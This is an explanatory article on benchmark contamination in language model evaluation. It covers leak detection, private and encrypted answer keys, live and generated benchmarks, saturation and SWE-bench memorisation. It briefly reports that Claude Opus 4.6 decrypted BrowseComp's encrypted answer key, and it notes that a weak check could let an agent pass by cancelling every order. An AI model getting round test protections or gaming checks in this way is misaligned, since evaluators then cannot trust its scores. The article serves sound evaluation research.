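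Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. A common statistical method, membership inference, checks whether the model predicts the test's text better than comparable text it was not trained on. This method often fails when the text appeared only a few times in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports experiments in which such checks found no meaningful signal in ordinary text at low repetition. It also found that the effect of contamination on scores shrinks as training continues.

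Another approach is to see whether the model can fill in a missing part of the test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They may have remembered the question or worked out what the options had in common. The models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could, which suggests that their scores did not depend mainly on memory. But the researchers note that a failed reconstruction does not prove that a model has never seen the question.

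Traces of leakage are more convincing when a model produces test content that it could not have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for such content in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after answering. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original apart from capitalization and spacing.

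| Share of test items leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5 points. The correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91% to 17%, and its real ability is probably in between.

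A low count in this test is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the benchmark. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and only 6.1% of HumanEval+, even though it had clearly seen the problems. A match can also be accidental. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and all four models had a match rate of 13% to 14% on it. The researchers attribute such matches to the way the benchmark is built.

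These methods can therefore show that a model has seen a key, but they can't rule this out for a closed model, whose weights and training data are private. Outsiders can't search its data and often can't get the probabilities that the statistical tests need, but they can still prompt it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess hidden parts of multiple-choice items. The models succeeded much more often on older public benchmarks than on newly generated ones, which suggests that they had seen the older ones. Failure on both could have meant that they had never seen the items, that they had learned only a reworded version, or that later training discouraged them from reciting text.

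### Keeping the key private

Evaluators have more reason to protect a key from the start if they can't tell afterwards whether it has leaked. Exposure can greatly inflate scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that were trained on public test sets. They got strong leaderboard scores on those tests without improving meaningfully on others.

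The simplest protection is to keep the test items private, though this prevents only direct leaks. Many benchmarks now publish just a sample. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of simple tasks that models still get wrong. The test has 544 prompts, and the company released about 20% of them.

Running a private test can expose it, because the questions have to reach the model. Navital Labs keeps 181 private tasks for testing agents on Indian workflows, runs them only on its own computers and does not send them to free hosted services. *Navital Gym* (2026) describes this as "our practice, not a technical guarantee". Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the developers of closed models, so they held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked.

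Researchers can also leak a private test when they publish their results. A team working with a restricted science benchmark stored no questions in its files, but a check before release found 5,669 matches with the test's text. The models had restated the questions in their reasoning, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains. The team could not publish those records openly, though other researchers would need them to fully reproduce the results.

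NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a sequestered testbed. Developers submit their models to NIST, which holds unpublished datasets from outside organisations and runs the models on them. The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. For now, it warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

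Outsiders can't correct a private answer key because they can't see it. Yue and Vance could find errors in MMLU because its questions and answers are public, but users of a private test depend on its owner's checks. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a private test of grammar and translation, argues that readers can trust the scores because the method is fully described and professional annotators have validated the judges. The paper also admits that the questions aren't replaced over time, so each use exposes the test a little more.

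Evaluators can compromise by publishing most items and keeping a matching set private. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models can support language teaching, publishes 1,000 tasks with their reference answers and holds back a subset drawn in the same way. If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, the public tasks have probably leaked. Outsiders can still check the public answers, and the evaluator doesn't have to write a matching test years later, which is difficult.

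### Canary strings and encryption

L2-Bench also includes a canary string. This marker works only if developers search their training data for it and every copy of the benchmark still contains it, which was not the case for Humanity's Last Exam. *Train Once, Answer All* describes another use of canaries, in which unique secret tokens added to the text make it easier to tell statistically whether a model trained on it.

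Encryption stops a web crawler from collecting the answers in readable form. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, stores its answers in encrypted files, and its harness decrypts them only in memory. Because a judge model is given the correct answers, the benchmark's rules require evaluators to run it on their own machine or through a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives.

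Encryption cannot protect answers from everyone, because evaluators need a way to decrypt them. Anyone with the password can post the answers in plain text. A skilled enough agent may also be able to decrypt them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp's answer key. Angulo and colleagues list encryption together with a licence that forbids redistributing the data, which adds a legal remedy to the technical protection.

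### Publishing a key with random answers

Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators publish an answer key in which each answer is partly random. Suppose the shop's question becomes "Count the orders, then add either 0 or 1, choosing at random." With 4,812 orders, both 4,812 and 4,813 are valid answers. The evaluator flips a coin for each question to choose which one to publish.

A model that can count the orders but has not seen the key will match it half the time. If every question works this way, even a perfect model has an expected score of 50% without the key. A model that has memorised the key can score 100%, so a score well above 50% is evidence of contamination. On a 1,000-question test, a model that had not seen the key would reach 55% less than once in a thousand tries.

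The method can miss partial contamination. Write *p* for the share of questions that a model can solve honestly and *m* for the share whose published answers it has memorised. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its expected score is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*/2.

A model that can solve 80% of the questions and has memorised none of the answer key should score 40%. If it has memorised 10% of the key, it should score 46%, which is still below the 50% limit, so it wouldn't raise suspicion. It would exceed the limit only if it had memorised more than a sixth of the key. A weaker model could memorise even more before anyone noticed.

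Randomness also makes the score less precise. An evaluator can estimate an honest model's ability by doubling its score, but this also doubles the random error. For the model that can solve 80% of the questions, the evaluator would need six times as many questions to measure its ability as precisely as with an ordinary key.

The test detects only knowledge of the coin flips. If someone posts worked solutions that stop at 4,812 orders, a model that has learned them will still have to guess whether to add 1, so the test will miss the leak. The method also requires questions with several equally valid answers, which are easy to write for a count but harder for a medical diagnosis.

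### Replacing the questions

Evaluators can also accept that a key will leak and keep writing new ones. A live benchmark regularly adds questions that are newer than the training cutoffs of the models it tests. Two early examples from 2024 are LiveBench, which was designed to be updated monthly, and LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from programming competitions.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to web search. It first shows that BrowseComp, an older search test, poorly separated searching from remembering. Without web access, one model correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions in at least one of four attempts. This need not be contamination, because a model may have learned the facts from broad training data without having seen the questions. A search test can therefore become less useful over time even if its answer key never leaks.

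The new benchmark has 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before its creation. The facts come from six regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. The creators excluded widely reported events, which a model might learn soon after they happen, and facts that were likely to change. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped any question that could be answered from older pages alone.

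All 11 models scored below 2% without web search and between 28% and 43% with it. The paper reports that scores fell roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but its results show drops from about 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 scoring lowest on BrowseComp but beating five of the other models on the new test.

The lower scores could have meant that the new questions were harder. To check, the researchers gave people questions from both tests and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The similar results support the researchers' explanation that the models had relied on memory in the older test.

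A question about a recent event can still have an older answer. In one of the published examples, a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 leads to an earlier vulnerability in another program, and the question asks for the year of the earlier one, which is 2020. Training data from before 2026 would not show which program the question refers to, but a model could still guess a plausible year.

### How long does a live batch last?

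The 90-day window assumes that developers take more than 90 days to gather data and train a model on it. Outsiders can't verify a model's cutoff, and developers may add newer material in later training. The result below 2% applies to models available in spring 2026. A model trained that autumn could have learned both the events and the published questions, so evaluators would have to repeat the check without web search before reusing the batch. If the tested model has web access, a batch can leak as soon as someone posts its answers online.

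Replacing the questions also makes scores harder to compare. If one model scores 60% on the March batch and another scores 65% on the June batch, the second model may be better or the June questions may be easier. The evaluator can run both models on both batches, but the newer model may have trained on the March questions, and developers sometimes withdraw older models. Measuring each batch's difficulty with human solvers would help, but it takes many hours of work. LiveBrowseComp had three people attempt each question and dropped any question that someone solved within 30 minutes. At half an hour per attempt, the 335 remaining questions took about 500 hours, not counting the time spent writing and checking them.

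### When the top models get the same score

A test can stop being useful even if nothing leaks, because the best models all get similar scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and studied it in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best score, *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>, and divided it by the gap's estimated random error, SE. Their saturation index is

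*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/SE.

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated random error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the top five models score between 90% and 92%. Their formula treats it as a 100-question test and gives an index of 0.78, which is highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation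 categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 43% of those under two years old to 55% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a model that included other properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the saturation index, because more questions reduce the estimated error. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

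The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also compared saturation at only one point in time, so it did not directly measure whether private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

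The result is weak evidence about contamination, because the index measures only how close the top scores are. Models can converge on a private test because they have all become good at the task. Developers can also tune their models to a test's style over several years without seeing its questions. Contamination can make a test look less saturated if it affects only some models. Before the correction for leaked items, ERNIE's average was 5 points above the next-best base model's, so the leak made the benchmarks seem to separate the models more clearly.

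Akhtar and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. The GSM1k team did this in 2024, when they promised to publish the whole test in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. They expected that school maths would by then be too easy to show differences between new models.

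## How can a test compute its answers while it runs?

An evaluator can store a template for generating questions, such as the shop's parameterised question about orders above €*x*, instead of repeatedly writing new ones.

### From template to answer

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, explain the method with a simple problem. Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, so how many remain? They split it into three parts:

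- The template is the wording with blanks: one person has *n* apples and gives *k* to another, and the question asks how many remain.
- The generator picks values for the blanks, in this case two different names and two whole numbers with 0 < *k* < *n* < 100.
- The answer program checks that the values follow these rules and returns *n* − *k*.

During the test, the generator might pick *n* = 62 and *k* = 17. The template turns them into a question, the answer program returns 45, and the scorer compares the model's reply with 45. If *r* is the random input and *θ* the chosen values, the steps are

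*θ* = *G*(*r*), question = *T*(*θ*), (valid or not, answer) = *V*(*θ*),

where *G* is the generator, *T* the template and *V* the answer program. The test uses the question only if the values are valid. This check repeats rules that the generator should already follow, but it catches bugs. If a faulty generator let *k* exceed *n*, for example, the answer would be a negative number of apples.

The apple question has 4,851 possible pairs of numbers (99 × 98 / 2), few enough for a model to memorise. After 83 random draws, there is about an even chance that two of them use the same pair. The question has only 98 possible answers, the numbers 1 to 98. If every pair is equally likely, a model that always answers 1, the most common answer, will be right 2% of the time. An evaluator needs to check both the number of possible questions and the number of possible answers, because a template with endless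 questions but only yes-or-no answers would still let a model score 50% by guessing.

### Early examples

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates questions from scratch. For its arithmetic task, a program builds a random tree of calculations. The lowest level holds numbers from 1 to 10, each point above applies a random operation to the values directly below it, and the value at the top is the answer. The program then describes the tree in words. Adding levels makes the question harder.

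Two randomly drawn calculation trees are very unlikely to be identical. For a tree with four levels, ten possible numbers and six operations, the researchers' formula gives a chance of 1 in 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 4 in 100 trillion (they give a lower figure in their text, around 10⁻¹⁵). Some models with strong published scores, such as phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B, did poorly on these questions, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of contamination or poor training data. But a description of a calculation tree looks quite different from an ordinary maths problem, so the models may also have struggled with the unfamiliar format.

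Starting from existing problems allows a closer comparison, because the old and new versions are solved the same way. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) did this for MATH, a set of school competition problems, by rewriting 2,060 of its 5,000 test problems as code by hand. Running all the code once produces a complete set of new versions, called a snapshot. They planned to publish three snapshots every quarter and keep the code private.

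In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple used the same approach for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and drew 50 versions of each. Automated checks confirmed that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. People also read ten samples per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

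Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by over 12 percentage points for one model and around 15 for another. Variation of this size can arise by chance. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically score about 18 points higher on its best of 50 such sets than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues, however, took the variation as a sign of fragile reasoning.

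Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep them similar, and the larger numbers accounted for half of the significant changes. The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse on the new versions, since a small drop is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

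### When a model must solve every version

Srivastava and colleagues introduced two measures. Functional accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves both in the original form and in every snapshot. The reasoning gap is the percentage by which this falls short of the model's accuracy on the originals:

reasoning gap = (original accuracy − functional accuracy) / original accuracy.

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of MATH's 5,000 problems (25.98%) in their original form, but only 541 (10.82%) in the original form and all three snapshots. Its reasoning gap, the share of those 1,299 problems that it failed in at least one snapshot, was 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%. The code could not vary 239 of the 541 problems, so GPT-4 saw the same question each time, and only the other 302 changed.

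These measures can make a merely unreliable model look contaminated. Suppose a model has never seen any of the problems and has a 90% chance of solving each version, independently of the others. It should solve 90% of the originals, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the problems in all four versions. Its reasoning gap is 27% without any contamination. If *p* is the chance of solving each version and there are *k* snapshots, the expected gap is

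1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>,

so an evaluator can widen the gap simply by adding snapshots.

Independent slips probably don't explain most of the gap that Srivastava and colleagues measured. Such slips would have widened the gap with each added snapshot, from 10% with one to 19% with two and 27% with three in the example above. The measured gap was already close to its final size after one snapshot. Something made the new versions harder for the models, but not necessarily the loss of memorised answers. The researchers note that some versions contained numbers with ten or more digits.

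Faulty templates are another possible cause. One problem describes two spinners, the first with four numbered sections. In the published code, the generator can add numbers to this spinner, but the template still says it has four sections. GPT-4 solved the original problem but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Some of these versions may have been self-contradictory, but the researchers took the replies as a sign that GPT-4's original success was spurious.

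Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, show how much the all-or-nothing rule affects scores. They wrote up to five versions of each problem in three competition tests and calculated two scores from the same replies. The strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version, and the loose score is the average over all versions. The model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 73.9% on the original problems from a 2023 US school competition. Its strict score was 57.0%, a relative fall of 22.9%, but its loose score was 72.0%, a relative fall of 2.6%.

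The paper reports that six small models' scores on this test fell by 47.9% on average with the strict scores. With the loose scores, they fell by about 15%. The strict score is useful to someone who needs a model to get a calculation right every time. To find out whether a model has relied on familiar questions, an evaluator should compare its accuracy on the originals with its average accuracy on the new versions.

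### Letting a model write the recipe

Writing templates by hand limits how many problems an evaluator can cover. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance and Princeton University, had GPT-5 write the template, the generator and the answer program. Before using a recipe, their system checks that:

- the code runs on sample values;
- the generator produces valid values that do not make the problem trivial;
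- a language model finds no contradictions or ambiguities in the finished question;
- the answer program returns the known answer when given the original problem's values.

If a recipe fails a check, GPT-5 receives an error report and tries again, for up to 20 attempts in total. It produced a working recipe for all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for US school students. It succeeded for 89 of the 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set that is at least as hard as AIME. For the other 11, the system restated the original problem.

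The recipes cost about $100 in total for GSM8K and about $11 per problem for AIME. After that, producing another question with its answer only requires running the program.

Six auditors with science or mathematics PhDs then solved the AIME and Beyond-AIME questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 220, including the 11 restated originals. Finding no errors among the 209 new versions suggests, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 1.4%. But versions from the same recipe share an answer program, so they may share its errors. If each of the 149 recipes counts only once, the upper limit rises to 2.0%.

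Nobody audited the GSM8K versions. Checking them against the known answers offers limited protection, because some of GSM8K's stored answers are wrong and a program can pass by reproducing the error. Some evidence suggests that rewriting removed flaws instead of spreading them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original questions, but only 10 when the researchers gave them one new version of each.

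### Why did scores fall on AIME?

Cheng and colleagues gave the original problems and the new versions to 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every question five times. The table shows average accuracy, with one or two new versions per problem.

| Test | Original problems | New versions | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on new versions | Models that scored lower |
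|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 16 of 16 |

New values can lower a score because the model no longer recognises the problem or because the calculation has become harder. GSM8K and Beyond-AIME serve as controls to separate these causes. GSM8K is well known but easy, so its stable score suggests that rewriting does not confuse models or produce many wrong answers. Beyond-AIME is hard but less well known, so its nearly stable score suggests that rewriting does not generally make hard problems harder. Scores clearly fell only on AIME, which is both hard and well known.

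Scores also fell twice as far on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, which had been public for a year less. The new versions differed from the originals by similar amounts in both years. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the recipes instead of GPT-5, scores on AIME 2024 again fell about twice as far. GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, but writing the recipes gave it no visible advantage. It lost 15.3 points on AIME 2024, slightly more than average.

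This is good evidence that familiarity raised the AIME scores, but the size of the effect is less certain. The controls contain different problems from AIME, and there are only 30 AIME problems per year. If new values made four or five of those 30 too hard for every model, that alone could lower scores by 14 points. The reported confidence interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points reflects differences between the 16 models but not this uncertainty about the problems. Having other models write the recipes doesn't remove the uncertainty, because they started from the same 30 problems.

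In two of the paper's examples, a model solved the original problem but failed the new version. The first problem asks about colouring the corners of an octagon, and its solution considers up to four corners of one colour. The new version has 12 corners and requires cases with up to six. Gemini 3 Pro made a mistake in the case with five. Because the new version needs more work, this failure is weak evidence that the model relied on familiarity with the original. Extra difficulty can hardly explain the second failure. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid but failed on a 1 × 2 grid because it treated the grid as a 2 × 2 square.

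Having seen the original problem can also help a model after the values change. One AIME problem gives two measurements of a triangle, *R* and *r*, and asks for the product of two of its sides. The answer is always 6*Rr*. A model that remembers this formula from a published solution can answer every new version by putting in the new values, without working out why the formula holds. The fall in accuracy therefore understates the benefit of having seen the originals.

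Cheng and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by rewriting both an old problem set and one published after every model's training cutoff. If familiarity is the cause, scores should fall only on the old set.

The new versions can also change how models rank. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, about twice the average loss.

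### Making the problems harder

New values don't help much when the strongest models can already solve almost every version, so Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 change the calculation. In the apple example, Alice might buy *m* more apples after giving some away, so the answer becomes *n* − *k* + *m*.

The changed problem has no existing answer key, so GPT-5 judges the program's answer. It sees five proposed answers in random order. Two are the program's answer and three are slightly different numbers. The question passes if GPT-5 correctly labels at least four of the five, which random guessing would achieve about 19% of the time. In a trial on 50 questions, this rule let through one wrong answer and rejected three correct ones. Requiring five correct labels let through no wrong answers but rejected 14 correct ones.

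This check was much less reliable than comparison with a known answer. At the first audit, the experts accepted only 1,733 of the 2,299 harder questions (75.4%). Some programs mishandled values at the edge of the permitted range, some questions had two possible readings, and others used values that removed the difficulty. Repairs raised the usable total to 2,187 (95.1%). An evaluator can therefore reasonably use new versions of the same calculation without reviewing each one, but should have people check a changed calculation before using it.

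The changes made one set of problems harder and another easier. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 68.7%, and to 58.6% when a judge picked the hardest of up to five versions. But on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems chosen to be hard for strong models, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. The researchers suggest that requiring an answer that a program can compute and a judge can recognise makes a problem easier.

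### Do new values prevent leaks?

A parameterised question protects against memorised answers only if its values are new to the model. Once an evaluator publishes a set of generated questions, the answers to that set are fixed and can leak like those of any other published test. Mirzadeh and colleagues published both their templates and their 5,000 generated questions, so a later model may have trained on those exact questions.

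Answers to unpublished versions can also be worked out before the test. Programs usually generate random values from a starting number called a random seed, and the same seed always gives the same values. Srivastava and colleagues calculated their seed from the original question and the name of the month, such as "Dec-2023", so anyone who obtained their code could work out next month's answers in advance. Cheng and colleagues calculate their seed from the problem identifier, the generator identifier and the draw number, so their answers would also be predictable if the code and identifiers became public.

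Predictable seeds let another laboratory recreate the same test. An evaluator can keep this benefit without exposing the answers early if they choose a secret random seed on the day of the test and publish it with the results.

What the generator changes also matters. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) includes code that varies 100 problems from a university mathematics competition. For 63 of them, the code changes only the names of the variables, so the final answer stays the same and a model that has memorised it can still be right. All 19 models tested were less accurate on the varied problems, and the strongest, o1-preview, dropped by 19.6 points. The code is public and meant for evaluators to run themselves, but developers can also use it to generate practice questions.

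### Training on the generator

Developers already train models on questions from generators, because these programs can supply unlimited questions and mark the answers automatically. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a public library of over 100 generators for training, covering algebra, logic, geometry and puzzles. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators for questions about images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated questions with worked answers as ordinary training text. A generator written for testing can also be used for training, and Cheng and colleagues recommend theirs for both.

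If the model learns only the templates, Angulo and colleagues call the result distributional contamination. The score means more if the model can also apply what it has learned to other problems.

Some of the learning appears to transfer to other problems. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that training Llama 2 models on their generated questions improved results on six existing benchmarks. In *REASONING GYM*, a model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved substantially at mathematics, and training on the generators also raised scores on MATH and GSM8K. But a model may still improve much more on the templates it practised than on other problems, so its score on those templates can exaggerate its general ability.

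Cheng and colleagues describe two ways evaluators can check for this by keeping some material out of training. They can hold back some draws from a familiar recipe to test whether the model can handle new values, or hold back whole recipes to test whether it can also handle new calculations. Suppose a developer has trained a model on the shop's question about orders above €*x* between two dates. Testing it with new dates would show whether it had learned that query, but the evaluator would need a different question, such as one about repeat customers, to test whether it could use the database more generally.

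An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer discloses which generators it used, or if the evaluator keeps some recipes private. However, outsiders can't check private recipes for errors.

### Computing answers from live data

An answer program can do more than arithmetic on invented numbers. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, describe a system from IBM that generates questions requiring both web research and calculation. It works in this order:

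1. It picks something from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as Mount Fuji.
2. It looks up the figures for a formula, such as the mountain's height for a formula that gives air pressure at the summit.
3. It computes the answer.
4. A language model writes a question that describes the mountain through clues without naming it.

To answer, a model has to identify the mountain, find its height and apply the formula. The system then discards questions that its own language model can answer from memory, followed by those it can answer with a browser and other tools.

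Expert reviewers judged 268 of 354 generated questions (76%) to be valid. Two reviewers agreed on only 76% of the questions in a shared sample, so one of the researchers made the final decisions. Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 relied on incorrect or outdated data. Most of those were about company finances, where the figures change every quarter, so even a correct program gives a wrong answer if its input is out of date. The researchers propose rerunning the calculations on current data, as the evaluator does with the shop's live order count.

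Most of the other faults came from the wording. In 24 questions, the clues did not clearly point to a single answer, and in 19 the language model misstated a fact. For example, it wrote that an organism produced a compound when the database recorded only that researchers had found the compound in that organism. Discarding the questions that a model can solve probably raised the share of faulty ones, because when the answer marked correct is wrong, a model is unlikely to give it.

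Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the valid questions. It identified the right subject 86% of the time but gave the right final answer only 20% of the time. The tested models failed mostly because they recalled approximate figures instead of using the exact ones from the source. They rarely miscalculated.

### Proving the answer

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks answers by proof. One language model rewrites a maths problem, and another translates the new version into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A third model tries to prove the answer. The system keeps the problem only if Lean accepts the proof and the proved answer is the quantity the question asks for.

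The researchers compared RePro with VarBench, an earlier method that uses templates and answer programs. VarBench gave the correct answer for 95.1% of its rewritten GSM8K problems and 87.4% of its rewritten MATH problems. All of RePro's answers were correct, as expected, since it discards any problem without a proof. People who checked 2,400 questions from RePro and the other methods agreed with all the automatic verdicts.

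Lean can confirm that an answer follows from the translated problem, but it can't confirm that the translation matches the original wording. RePro uses a language model to compare the two and rejects the problem unless the model judges them consistent three times in a row.

Requiring a proof also limits which problems the test can include. RePro produced a usable version of 88% of GSM8K problems but only 59% of MATH problems, with lower rates at higher difficulty levels. It produced usable versions of very few AIME problems. Better provers should raise these rates. Until then, the test underrepresents hard problems, so evaluators should compare a model's score on it only with the model's score on the original versions of the same problems.

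With that comparison, results on MATH were mixed. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, lost 21 points on the easiest problems, while some other models improved, often because the new version was clearer. Each rewritten problem is also a single question whose answer exists before the test, so RePro supplies a new stored answer key rather than computing answers during the run, and that key can leak like any other.

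### Tasks without an answer program

A test can compute an answer only if someone can write down exact rules for finding it. Srivastava and colleagues considered mathematics and coding suitable for their method, but not common sense, general knowledge or reading comprehension. Even some maths problems are unsuitable, because they have no number to change or their solution works only for one number. Cheng and colleagues also consider proofs and conceptual multiple-choice questions unsuitable. Lee and colleagues exclude open-ended synthesis, argument and explanations of causes.

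An evaluator can still generate new questions for such tasks, but needs some way other than a program to establish the answers. Cheng and colleagues made 871 new versions of 198 graduate-level science questions and used language models to check the answers. Average accuracy was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the new versions. They report this result separately because no program had computed the answers.

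*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the whole process. One model writes a short passage, for example one with a sentence that does not belong. A second checks that the question is clear and fair, and a third tries to answer it. If the third model succeeds, the first writes a harder version; otherwise, the question enters the test.

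This process can keep producing new questions, but their answers are only as reliable as the models that write and check them. If the first model marks the wrong sentence and the second misses the mistake, a third model that picks the right sentence appears to have failed, and the faulty question enters the test.

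## What changes when a test checks a program or an action?

A behaviour check accepts any method that produces the right result. In the shop's cancellation task, the agent can cancel the unpaid orders with one database command or by clicking through them one at a time. The script also has to check that all other orders are unchanged. This check is easy to forget, and without it an agent that cancels every order passes the test.

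Checks on a program's behaviour have the same two parts. If a model has to fix a bug, one set of tests confirms that the bug is gone and another that everything else still works. On a website, the script can look for something that exists only after the action. For instance, in *TimeWarp* (2026), Ishmam and Marino changed a simulated shop's ordering system so that it generates a unique confirmation code once an order is complete.

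A test that checks a program or an action has no single answer to memorise, but a model can still reuse a working solution. For the best-known tests of this kind, working solutions have been public for years.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub and that the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The scorer then runs tests that the model was not given. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others are regression tests, which should pass both before and after.

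Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, and some of the reports were too vague to act on. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The human fix and the tests existed before SWE-bench did, so a model can learn the fix without seeing the benchmark. Developers who train models on code usually collect recent versions of popular projects, and a fix made in 2019 is normally still in the 2025 version. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code.

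### What the models remembered

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI presented evidence that this had happened to the benchmark. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description. The questioning model could see the fix and might have revealed it, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

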